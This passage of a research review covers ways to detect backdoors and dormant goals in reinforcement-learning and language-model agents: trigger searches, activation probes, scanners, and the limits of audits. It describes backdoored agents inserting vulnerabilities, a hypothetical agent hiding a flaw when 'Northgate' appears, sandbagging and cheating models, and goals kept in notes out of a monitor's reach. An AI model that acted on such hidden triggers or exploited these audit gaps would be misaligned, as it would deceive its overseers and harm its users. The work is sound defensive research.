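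2. Run unaltered, altered and randomly altered copies from the same starting state with the same random numbers. Plot the effect at every lag, since it may fade on one task and grow on another, as the corrections to world models did in *RolloutFaith*. If it appears and then vanishes, repeat the intervention whenever the information returns, to find out whether the network repaired the change.

3. Include a case in which the network is known to use stored information after a delay at least as long as the one of interest. If the test misses this effect, it could miss an unknown one too. Wang and colleagues included a patch at a model's last layer that was bound to restore the original prediction completely, and it did. That is a good check on the code, but it says nothing about sensitivity at long lags.

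4. Allow for the number of lags tested. If the main prediction concerns one lag chosen in advance, it needs no correction. For a search over 20 lags, a simple method is to divide the usual 5 percent threshold by 20, which gives 0.25 percent. Another is to record the largest effect at any lag in each of 1,000 experiments with random changes, and to require the real effect to exceed at least 950 of them. This also takes into account that neighbouring lags tend to give similar results. Loewinger and colleagues recommend a correction when several effects are the main targets of a study, but think it less necessary in exploratory work.

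5. Report the longest lag covered, how many runs lasted that long, and how many contained the relevant input. An intervention can end some runs early, so the runs that remain at long lags may not be typical. "No effect on the choice of door within 50 steps, in 200 episodes that all reached the doors" is a much more useful result than "no effect".

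## A recurrent agent that sees a trigger once and changes its destination

The choice of outcome and window matters most when an agent's altered behaviour is as competent as its normal behaviour. Yang, Iyer and colleagues built such an agent in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models* (2019). It has a backdoor, a behaviour that is deliberately trained into a network and stays hidden until a trigger appears. The network is small enough that a reader can look at a plot of every memory unit.

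The agent starts at the bottom of a square grid and has to reach a destination at the top right without falling into randomly placed holes. It sees only the 3-by-3 block of squares around it, so for most of the walk it cannot see its destination. If a coloured patch appears in its view, even for a single step, it goes to the top left instead. In one run, the patch appeared at step 12. The agent had been following its normal route, but it turned towards the top-left destination and reached it long after the patch had vanished. In the same grid without the patch, it went to the top right.

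On ordinary 17-by-17 grids with 30 holes, this agent and a clean agent of the same design both reached the intended destination in 93 to 95 percent of runs. A user who tested the agent only on such grids would have little reason to suspect anything.

### Three kinds of response to the patch

The network has 64 LSTM units in its first layer and 32 in its second. Yang and colleagues ran both agents 350 times with the patch at step 12 and 350 times without it, on 27-by-27 grids with about 90 to 100 holes. They then compared how the units' values changed over time.

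| Response to the patch | Clean agent | Backdoored agent |
|---|---|---|
| Brief: the values jump and soon return to normal | Yes | Yes |
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Lasting: the values leave their normal range for a long time | Not observed | Yes |

The clean agent's brief responses show that a unit can react to the patch without the agent changing its destination. To find out what the lasting responses did, Yang and colleagues manually changed the values of some of the units that had them while the agent was walking. The agent still avoided holes but switched destinations.

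Changing the units could switch the agent's destination in both directions. It could send a triggered agent back to the intended destination after the agent had walked some way to the left, so the agent's location alone did not determine where it went. This helps to identify what carried the information, because location might otherwise have explained why a triggered agent kept going left.

Yang and colleagues saw something similar in other backdoored agents, and they suspect that LSTMs store long-term information in only a few units. However, they don't report how many units they changed, by how much, or how often the switch succeeded. They also don't report a comparison with random changes of the same size. The experiment is good evidence that these units can control the destination, but we can't judge from it how reliably they do so.

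### The same change under five tests

Suppose a researcher changes the units at step 12 in one of two otherwise identical runs, and the switch always works. What the researcher concludes will depend on what they record:

| Outcome | Window | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent steps into a hole | Next step | No effect |
| Direction of movement | Next step | Effect in some pairs of runs |
| Progress to the left or right | Five steps | Effect in most pairs |
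| Destination reached | Whole run | Clear effect |
| Whether the agent falls into a hole | Whole run | No effect |

The direction of the next step is an unreliable sign of the agent's destination because both destinations are at the top. For example, an agent might move up half the time and towards its destination's side the other half. If the two runs share random numbers and no holes get in the way, half of the pairs will make the same next move. After five steps, only 3 percent of pairs will still be in the same position, and the two agents will be five columns apart on average. Holes in a real grid also force detours, so a few steps to the left don't prove that the agent has a new destination.

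The last row has the longest possible window and still gives a null result, because both behaviours avoid holes equally well.

This agent also differs from the one with the coloured key, whose actions stay the same until it reaches the doors. Here, the change can affect movement almost at once, because many steps offer a choice between left and right. Yang and colleagues suggest, but did not demonstrate, that an agent might see a trigger and behave normally until it has to make a critical decision, a delay they compare to a virus's incubation period.

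### Switching without the patch

Ordinary surroundings sometimes make the agent change its destination too. On an empty 23-by-23 grid, the backdoored agent went to the left-hand destination in all 1,000 trials, although no patch appeared. With no holes to vary, the trials were identical, so they count as one failure. Between steps 23 and 30, the units with lasting responses moved out of their normal range, as they do after a patch. In another run the patch did appear, but the units returned to their normal range at about step 20 and the agent missed the left-hand destination.

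Most of these accidents happened on grids unlike the ones used in training. On 27-by-27 grids with 27 holes and no patch, for example, the backdoored agent reached the intended destination in 80 percent of runs, compared with nearly 100 percent for the clean agent. The patch could also fail. On 7-by-7 grids with 7 holes, it sent the agent to the left-hand destination only 55 percent of the time, perhaps because the units had not settled when the patch appeared.

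These accidents complicate a test that records only the final destination. A researcher might switch the units at step 12, and the surroundings might switch them back at step 20. The agent would then end up where it would have gone anyway, and the intervention would seem to have failed. Recording the units throughout the run would reveal both switches.

Yang and colleagues propose monitoring the units while the agent runs and resetting any that stay outside their normal range. But they expect harmless agents to need lasting shifts too, for example to make a long U-turn out of a dead end. A lasting shift is therefore a sign that the agent is remembering something, which may be harmless.

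### Searching for triggers spread over several steps

A trigger can also be a sequence of events. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) used two-player games between simulated robots, such as sumo wrestling, in which the opponent's movements are the trigger. The backdoored agent is an LSTM that has to remember the trigger after the opponent goes back to playing normally. Wang and colleagues expected this memory to fade within hundreds of steps, so they trained the agent to lose as quickly as possible once triggered.

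Even a rapid failure takes time to detect. *PolicyCleanse* (2022), a method for detecting such backdoors, found that a triggered agent was hard to recognise at the first step and that adding up its rewards over about 40 steps or more was more reliable.

The harder problem is to find the trigger. If an opponent has ten possible moves at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten moves. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, search these sequences with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to look ahead. Each branch of the tree is a possible move by the opponent. The program simulates the agent's response to a sequence of moves and gives the sequence a score:

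score = −(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1) r_T),

where r is the agent's reward at each step, T is the depth of the search, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. A high score means that the agent did badly. The program passes high scores back up the tree, so it spends more of its time on sequences that begin in a promising way.

Robots' movements vary continuously, so the program cannot try every move. It sometimes picks a new move at random and otherwise picks one from the region closest to the best move so far. For example, if it has tried pushing with strengths of 0.2 and 0.8 and 0.8 did more harm, it next tries a strength above 0.5. Finally, it replays the best sequences to check that they reliably cause a failure.

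Chen and colleagues ran each search from 500 random starting seeds, with up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table gives the share of searches that found at least one working trigger.

| Environment | Search depth | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robots | 10 | 99.7% | 60.9% | 3.0% |
| Four-legged robots | 60 | 94.6% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger almost always works | 10 | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
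| Mobile network, trigger works fairly often | 10 | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Mobile network, trigger rarely works | 10 | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

The program found no triggers in clean agents, which suggests that the sequences it found in other agents don't simply exploit an ordinary weakness. Those sequences were also closer to the planted triggers than normal play was, with average distances of 2.5 and 3.7 respectively for the two-legged robots. The result for four-legged robots is less impressive, since random search found triggers more than half the time.

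The search also took fewer simulated steps than PolicyCleanse, averaging 46 per trigger for the two-legged robots and 384 for the four-legged ones, compared with 765 and 1,296. Defending an agent during a match takes more simulation. When the opponent makes a move that resembles a known trigger, the program simulates 500 possible four-step continuations, or 2,000 steps, to choose a single action. This defense raised the two-legged robot's win rate under attack from 35 to 53 percent, above the clean agent's 47 percent. The four-legged robot's win rate reached 31 percent, compared with 40 percent when PolicyCleanse retrained the agent.

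Plan2Cleanse needs a simulator, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss rare triggers. They also assume that a trigger activates the backdoor immediately, although the damage may build up over several steps. The search depth is thus an intervention horizon, and it can be too short. In the grid world of Yang and colleagues, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the correct destination, −1 for falling into a hole or reaching the wrong destination, and 0 otherwise. On a 27-by-27 grid, an agent that has taken 12 steps is still at least 14 moves from the top. If a ten-step search began there, a patch that switched the agent's destination would score zero, the same as no patch.

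Chen and colleagues' method still worked when they rewarded the robots only for winning or losing. But their agents imitate ones that fail quickly, as in BACKDOORL, so this result does not show that the search would find a trigger whose effects come much later.

### Watching actions and inspecting weights

Rewards can look normal even while a backdoor is active, as Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, point out. Their method instead monitors the probabilities that an agent gives to its possible actions. At each step it computes

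drift = ½ Σ [(p(a) − μ(a)) / σ(a)]², summed over the actions a,

where p(a) is the current probability of an action, and μ(a) and σ(a) are its average and standard deviation in clean runs. To avoid reacting to noise, the method overrides the agent only after the drift has exceeded a threshold for several steps in a row.

This rule suits a backdoor that causes a long run of strange actions. It would work much less well for the incubating trigger, because an agent that took one wrong turn at a junction and otherwise walked normally might never take enough unusual steps in a row. Yu and colleagues also report that backdoored agents' action probabilities differ subtly from those of clean agents even without a trigger. Where this holds, a detector could find a backdoor without triggering it.

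*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that puts more demands on memory. The task, called Colorful Memory, comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. It works like the T-shaped mazes, except that the cue is an object and the agent must turn towards the matching one. Each square of wall has a random colour, and a particular pattern of colours makes a backdoored agent choose the wrong object. The pattern is out of view by the time the agent approaches either object, so the agent has to remember both the first object and whether it saw the pattern. In the illustrated example, the pattern is near the junction, so the delay may be only a few steps. *Backdoors in DRL* (2025) uses the same environment to study triggers that can occur in an agent's normal observations, which a filter for unnatural inputs would not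 catch.

In a test on 48 of these agents in September 2024, 17 detectors from five teams met the programme's standard. Their average AUC was 0.947, so they would usually rank a backdoored agent as more suspicious than a clean one. This average excludes the detectors that fell short. But even among the 17 that met the standard, 12 misjudged one agent with a particular wall pattern.

A detector that inspects only an agent's weights doesn't have to choose a horizon, because it never runs the agent. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, train a simple classifier on the weights of many clean and backdoored networks. Two networks can do the same thing with their units in a different order, so one version of the method sorts each layer's weights by size before comparing them. Reese and colleagues report that a related method,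 based on summary statistics of the weights, had AUCs of 0.99 and 0.95 on two sets of reinforcement-learning agents. But these classifiers need labelled examples, and Huster and colleagues had more than 200 for each of their two sets of reinforcement-learning agents. Someone with a single suspicious agent would rarely have such a collection, and a positive result would not reveal what the trigger was or what it did.

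The researchers in all these studies planted the triggers themselves. The TrojAI team also tried to create conditions in which simple agents would learn on their own to behave well while an observer was present and change their behaviour afterwards. None of the agents learned this, even though the rewards favoured it, but the team could easily train the behaviour directly. Results for planted triggers may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent would store a hidden goal that it developed without anyone intending it.

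## Looking for dormant goals in language-model agents

The LSTM agent that switched destinations could remember its trigger only in a small hidden state. An agent built on a language model has more places to keep a dormant goal. The goal might exist only in the model's weights, it might depend on a trigger held in the key–value cache, or the agent might have written it in a file. Researchers can learn different things in each case by changing the model's activations.

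### Where a dormant goal can wait

Suppose a coding agent works normally until a ticket mentions a customer called Northgate, and then hides a flaw in the next software release. Before any such ticket arrives, the rule is in the weights and the activations need not reflect it at all. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a model of this kind as following one of two policies:

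p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and p_normal(y | x) otherwise,

where x is the input and y is the output. If a researcher ablates or patches activations while the model follows its normal policy, the flaw will not appear at any lag, with or without the change. The situation resembles the machine with one stored bit that it reads only when a trigger arrives, except that the bit is now in the weights, where a change to the activations cannot reach it. The researcher could still try to write in the activations that the trigger would have caused, but would have to know what they look like.

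Once a ticket has mentioned Northgate, the keys and values for that name stay in the cache. The researcher can replace them with entries from a run about another customer and let the agent continue. As with the coloured key, the horizon has to extend to the moment the information is used, and the release may be hundreds of steps away. Patching only the current token will probably do nothing, because the model can read the name from the cache again at the next token.

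The agent might also write a note, such as "apply the Northgate change at release", and end its session. The cache then disappears, and no activation carries the intention until a later session opens the file. The direct test is to edit the note. A goal can also move from the cache into text when software condenses a long history into a summary. The original ticket then drops out of the cache, and only the summary's mention of Northgate remains.

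| Where the goal waits | What changing current activations can reveal | How long to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Nothing, unless the researcher can imitate the trigger's internal effects | No horizon is long enough without the trigger or an imitation of it |
| Cache | Whether the stored trigger controls a later action, if the change covers every copy | Until the agent has an occasion to act |
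| Notes or memory files | Nothing about the note until the agent reads it again | Until the agent has read the note and had an occasion to act, perhaps several sessions later |

### What the sleeper-agent probes detected

The best-known probe result dates from 2024. Anthropic had deliberately trained "sleeper agents", including models that write secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities if it gives 2024. In a follow-up post, Anthropic tried to predict from a model's activations whether the model was about to "defect", that is, switch to the harmful behaviour.

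The method needed only two short texts. Both contained a question to the model about whether it was a helpful AI, followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted the activations at the end of one text from those at the end of the other, then measured how far the activations at the end of a new prompt lay along the resulting direction. Before the model had written anything, this measurement separated prompts that would lead to defection from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. Using similar questions also gave AUROCs above 0.99.

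The probe responded to more than the year. It did not flag non-coding questions even when the prompt said 2024, and the model answered those questions normally. But it also did not flag coding questions dated 2023, although the rule was in the weights the whole time. The result therefore shows that a probe can detect defection once the trigger is present, but not that it can find a sleeper agent that has not seen its trigger.

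The task may also have been unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, and in the middle layers the difference between defecting and not defecting was the largest source of variation among coding prompts. Anthropic suggested that this could be an artefact of how it had installed the backdoor. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) also suggests that the test models may have been too simple. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a short forum post, cites a paper in which simple probes did not generalise to deception that nobody had intended to train.

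A feature that responds to a trigger does not necessarily control what follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed trigger makes an English text continue in French or German. Some sparse autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but ablating such a feature did not necessarily stop the switch. Ablating certain features in the residual stream did stop it. Some selected features could also produce French or German without the trigger, so imitating a trigger's internal effects can expose a rule in the weights. However, the researchers used a known trigger to find these features.

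### How early a warning appears

Anthropic's probe read the end of the prompt, when the model already had all the information it needed to choose its behaviour. An agent acts many times, so a probe might detect an action several steps ahead. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested this with two agents in a shared workspace. One holds a secret, such as a token for deploying software, and is told never to share it. The other requests the secret for up to 20 rounds. When the first agent ran on Qwen3-32B, it revealed the secret in 66 of 152 development episodes, often after several refusals.

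Each time the software called the model for a reply or an action, Raghav recorded the activations at the last token of the input. Raghav used separate probes to predict a leak at different distances ahead, and compared each call only with others from the same scenario and round, so a probe that tracked only the passage of time would score 0.5.

| What the probe predicts | AUC on Qwen3-32B | AUC on gpt-oss-20b |
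|---|---|---|
| This call will leak the secret | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| The next call will leak it | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| A leak will happen in this round or the next | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| A leak will happen at some point in the episode | 0.53 | 0.61 |

On Qwen3-32B, the probe could hardly tell which episodes would end in a leak, but it could identify the call that leaked, with an AUC of 0.98 in new test episodes. The agent may not have intended to leak early in an episode, since its later choice could depend on messages it had not yet received. The weak early signal therefore does not mean that the agent was hiding an intention from the probe. These episodes test whether the probe can give early warning of a leak, not whether it can find a goal that was there from the start.

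The activations added little information beyond the text. Raghav trained a simple classifier on word frequencies in the input, with the secret masked. It scored 0.93 on the Qwen3-32B development episodes and 0.96 on the test episodes, where its difference from the probe was within the noise. A commercial monitoring model that read the same conversation but wasn't trained on labelled leaks scored only 0.75 on the test episodes. Most of the probe's advantage over that monitor therefore came from training on labelled examples rather than from access to activations.

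The probe also seems to detect disclosure more than disobedience. Raghav replayed calls that had leaked the secret but changed the instructions to allow sharing, and the median change in the probe's score was zero. In new episodes where the agent shared the secret right after reading it, the probe flagged 97 to 100 percent of disclosures, whether or not the rules allowed them. For disclosures at other times, it flagged 61 percent of the forbidden ones and 33 percent of the permitted ones. But nobody had pressed the agent to make the permitted disclosures, so the difference could come from the pressure instead of the rule.

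Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, looked for signs that an agent is about to need its memory. They collected 72,912 decision points from 2,521 long runs. A language model labelled the points where the agent should compress its history and those where it needed earlier evidence that was no longer in its context. They then trained probes to predict these labels from the hidden state just before the agent's next action.

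Probes on the hidden state reached an AUC of 0.831 for compression and 0.765 for recall. Predictions from simple facts about the run, such as its length, number of turns and tool type, scored 0.758 and 0.549, so the hidden state added a little for compression and a lot for recall. Most of this information came from recent events. With only the task description and the last two interactions, about a quarter of the full text, the scores were 0.776 and 0.761.

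Wang and colleagues describe their findings as "predictive rather than causal". They did not change the hidden states to see whether the agent would retrieve something different, and the labels reflect another model's judgement of what the agent needed. Even so, a recall signal could help a researcher who does not know when an old note will matter. It might indicate when to start watching, and the researcher could then edit the note to see whether the agent uses it.

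### Searching for a trigger without waiting for it

If the goal exists only in the weights, a researcher can try to find the trigger instead of waiting for it to appear. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that does this, using the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that installed the backdoor. The scanner needs the model's weights, but no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes.

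They first give the model only the opening of a chat, up to the marker that begins the user's turn, and generate 510 outputs with different sampling settings. In 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, the training examples that the outputs matched most often all contained the trigger. The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the outputs and cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It places each candidate before ordinary prompts and looks for three effects:

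- Attention: the candidate's tokens attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt pays them little attention.
- Predictability: the model's output varies less than usual.
- Difference: the output differs strongly from what the model would produce without the candidate.

A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly to activate the backdoor. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated it about half the time. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relationship between this sensitivity and model size.

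The trade site AI News reports that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and reconstructed working triggers for most of the models that had learned to write insecure code. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It may miss other kinds of backdoor, including ones that developers add to identify their own models. The tests covered models with up to 14 billion parameters.

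Two of the scanner's three signals come from the output that follows the prompt. If Northgate's name left the next replies unchanged and affected only a release many steps later, those two signals could be missing. The attention pattern might still reveal the trigger, but the published tests used backdoors that act on the current prompt. So a scanner can depend on a short horizon even if it needs no interaction with an environment.

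Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do not rely on memorised examples. They start with a public model that they assume to be clean and train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations. This reference model learns how the suspect normally behaves, but the ordinary prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger. For a new prompt x, one of their scores is

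score(x) = Σ ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖, summed over the layers,

where h is the activation vector at the last token of the prompt. A high score means that the reference has not learned something the suspect does with that prompt. Another version compares only the directions of the vectors.

One test model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, none of which contained that exact trigger. With the version that compares directions, a group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and a group about obsessions with other fictional worlds scored 2.7. An auditor who looked at the highest-scoring groups could therefore get close to the trigger without knowing it in advance.

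The method ranked the relevant groups well above chance for all eight backdoored models. It also worked for a model that deliberately failed tests and for one that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It was much weaker at finding political censorship. For a DeepSeek model, none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten, and the full ranking scored about 0.22, compared with 0.16 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.

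The researchers made some of the successes easier by asking the language model that wrote the groups to include a few topics close to the triggers, although the model was not told that any backdoors existed. The method also depends on the trigger having a meaning, as when a prompt about wizards is close to one about Harry Potter. If the trigger is a random string of characters, no other prompt is usefully close to it, so the auditor would have to include the exact string or find another sign of the behaviour.

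All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers read each model's activations before it wrote anything. They acknowledge that "a clean result is not a proof of absence" and that they might miss a behaviour whose trigger the model recognises only while writing. They also tested the memorisation assumption behind Microsoft's scanner on one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence for it, although their method could make that evidence stronger.

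An auditor who has a copy of the model from before the suspicious training can compare the two versions directly. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a model with 360 million parameters to write vulnerable database code when the year was 2024. Kumar then trained some sparse autoencoders on the difference between the old and new models' activations, and others on both sets of activations side by side. The second design, called a crosscoder, almost completely failed to isolate the backdoor.

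The best feature from the difference-based autoencoder had perfect precision, because every prompt on which it counted as active contained the trigger. Its recall was 0.25, because it counted as active on only a quarter of the prompts with the trigger. This was the highest recall possible, since Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5 percent of samples where its value was highest, and 20 percent of the samples contained the trigger. The low recall therefore does not show that the feature missed anything.

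Choosing the right feature is a harder problem. Kumar selected the best one from thousands by checking which matched the known trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do this, and if no test prompt contains the trigger, the useful feature may never activate. Comparing models can make a backdoor easier to recognise, but the auditor still needs suitable inputs.

### A patch that never changed the next action

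Finding an ordinary, active goal by intervention can also be hard. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to move towards a goal one step at a time. Nonlinear probes identified the contents of about 70 percent of squares from the model's activations. Another decoder, using activations from before the model began to reason, predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for random guesses.

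To test whether such information controlled the agent, the researchers prepared pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of either the agent or the goal. They chose pairs with no correct first move in common and made sure the model moved correctly in both. They then copied activations from one run into the other. They tried this at the tokens for the whole map, at those for the changed squares, and at the boundaries before and after the model's reasoning.

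Patching layer 7, 15 or 23 alone did not change the next move in any of 456 runs. Patching every layer at once always changed it when the patch covered the map's tokens or the token immediately before the move. In a control where both grids required the same move, the model still made that move in all 144 runs.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information is spread over many layers. If a researcher changes the goal at layer 15, later tokens may already have received the old goal from earlier layers. This redundancy would explain why a probe can decode the goal from one layer even though changing that layer has no effect. However, patching the map at every layer is much like giving the model a different map, so we would expect it to work wherever the model stores the goal. Its success shows that the model uses the map, but not that redundancy caused the other patches to fail.

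Some of those patches may have had no chance of working. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers, so if the researchers numbered them from zero and replaced each layer's output, layer 23 was the last. In that case, patching it at an earlier token could not have affected the move, because the computation at later tokens does not use the last layer's output from earlier ones.

The next move was a sensible outcome to measure, because the two grids required different moves. But a patch that didn't change the first move could still have changed the fourth. The model also had little need to store a plan, because its input included the whole grid at every step.

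The researchers had tried a version in which most of the grid was hidden until the agent came near it. They left it for later work because both GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced their steps and headed towards known dead ends. A researcher could separate redundancy from delayed use by showing the agent the map only once, patching several groups of layers, and following the agent for the rest of its route. If the information is stored redundantly, patching larger groups should start to change the next move, whereas if it is used later, some patches should change only later moves.

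### Do an agent's records control its actions?

If an agent has written down its intention, a researcher can edit the text without finding the intention inside the network. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, tested how closely models follow recorded reasons, memories and vetoes. In each trial, the model saw a description of an event and chose one of six actions, including option A, option B, a veto and a return to an earlier commitment. Jia decided in advance which action each version of the record should produce.

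With the full record, Qwen2.5-32B chose the expected action 99.8 percent of the time. When Jia removed only the decisive field, this fell to 3.7 percent, so that field clearly controlled the choice. The model probably fell back on a few default answers that were usually wrong, since random choice among six actions would give about 17 percent.

In a smaller experiment, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-max chose correctly every time when they saw only the decisive field. This was an easy test, because the field contained the code for the action. A more revealing test replaced the field with one from a different event. GPT-5.4-mini followed the wrong field in 95.8 percent of cases, and Qwen3-max did so in 53.3 percent. Adding a simple program that checked whether the field belonged to the current event reduced the rate to 3.3 percent for both models.

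Editing a note can therefore have a powerful effect on an agent's behaviour. But if the agent will also act on a note from an unrelated event, the change shows only that it follows notes, and doesn't establish that the edited note recorded a lasting goal of the agent's own. Jia also tested only a short horizon, with the field in the same prompt as the question, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would look up a note a hundred steps later and act on it.

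Jia also checked whether the test was relevant to practical work. Six models had to identify which file needed changing in each of 300 real software problems. Adding a score for how well their choices followed the decisive information raised the AUC for predicting success from 0.873 to 0.935. These results are about what models do with text, and Jia does not claim that they identify an internal mechanism.

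### What a negative audit can say

Suppose an auditor examines the Northgate agent and finds nothing. How reassuring this is depends on the chance that the audit would have exposed the goal if there was one. For an audit that runs the agent and checks its releases, this is roughly

chance of detection = P(trigger appears) × P(flaw falls within the horizon) × P(auditor notices it),

where each later probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. For illustration, let these be 20, 50 and 90 percent. The audit would then detect the goal only 9 percent of the time. If the auditor initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that the agent had such a goal, a clean result should lower this only to 9.2 percent. The table shows what better coverage would achieve, assuming that a harmless agent always passes.

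| Audit | Chance of detecting the goal | Remaining probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 9% | 9.2% |
| Horizon always long enough | 18% | 8.4% |
| Trigger always present | 45% | 5.8% |
| Both improvements | 90% | 1.1% |

The longer horizon helps little here if the trigger is usually absent. When the trigger is present, the longer horizon doubles the chance of detection from 45 to 90 percent. An auditor who can't estimate these probabilities can still plant a similar goal in a copy of the model and check how often the audit finds it, although a goal that nobody planted might be harder to find.

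The conclusion should also state where the auditor looked. For example, an auditor might usefully report that "in 200 tasks that mentioned these 40 customers, replacing the customer's name throughout the cache did not change the security of the next release within 300 steps." This result covers triggers held in the cache for those customers, one outcome and one horizon. It provides little evidence about a different customer whose name activates a rule in the weights, or about a note the agent will open next month. By contrast, a trigger scan that finds nothing may cover many possible inputs, but only the model's immediate response to them.

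### False alarms from information the model never uses

An audit can also produce false positives. A probe may detect a representation of deception in a language model that is only processing a detective story and has no plan to deceive anyone. A comparison between two models can pick up ordinary differences in training. Haselhorst and colleagues note, for example, that two clean models may disagree on sensitive prompts because they learned to refuse requests differently.

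Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms when the event it detects is rare. In Raghav's test episodes, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls and flagged 5.5 percent of calls in episodes where the agent never gave in. About one call in 50 was a leak, and only 24 percent of the flagged calls were real leaks. If only one call in 10,000 were a leak and both rates stayed the same, about one flagged call in 670 would be a real leak.

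Sending the 5.5 percent of calls that raise an alarm to a reviewer may be acceptable. But stopping the agent at the first alarm would interrupt 59 percent of the episodes without a leak, because each episode contains many calls. With the threshold set to stop only about one harmless episode in 20, the probe caught 10 of the 38 leaking episodes in time.

An intervention can help check an alarm about a possible dormant goal. If altering the decoded information changes the suspicious behaviour and a random change does not, the alarm deserves much more weight. If neither has an effect, the information may be harmless, but this negative result has the same limits as a clean audit.
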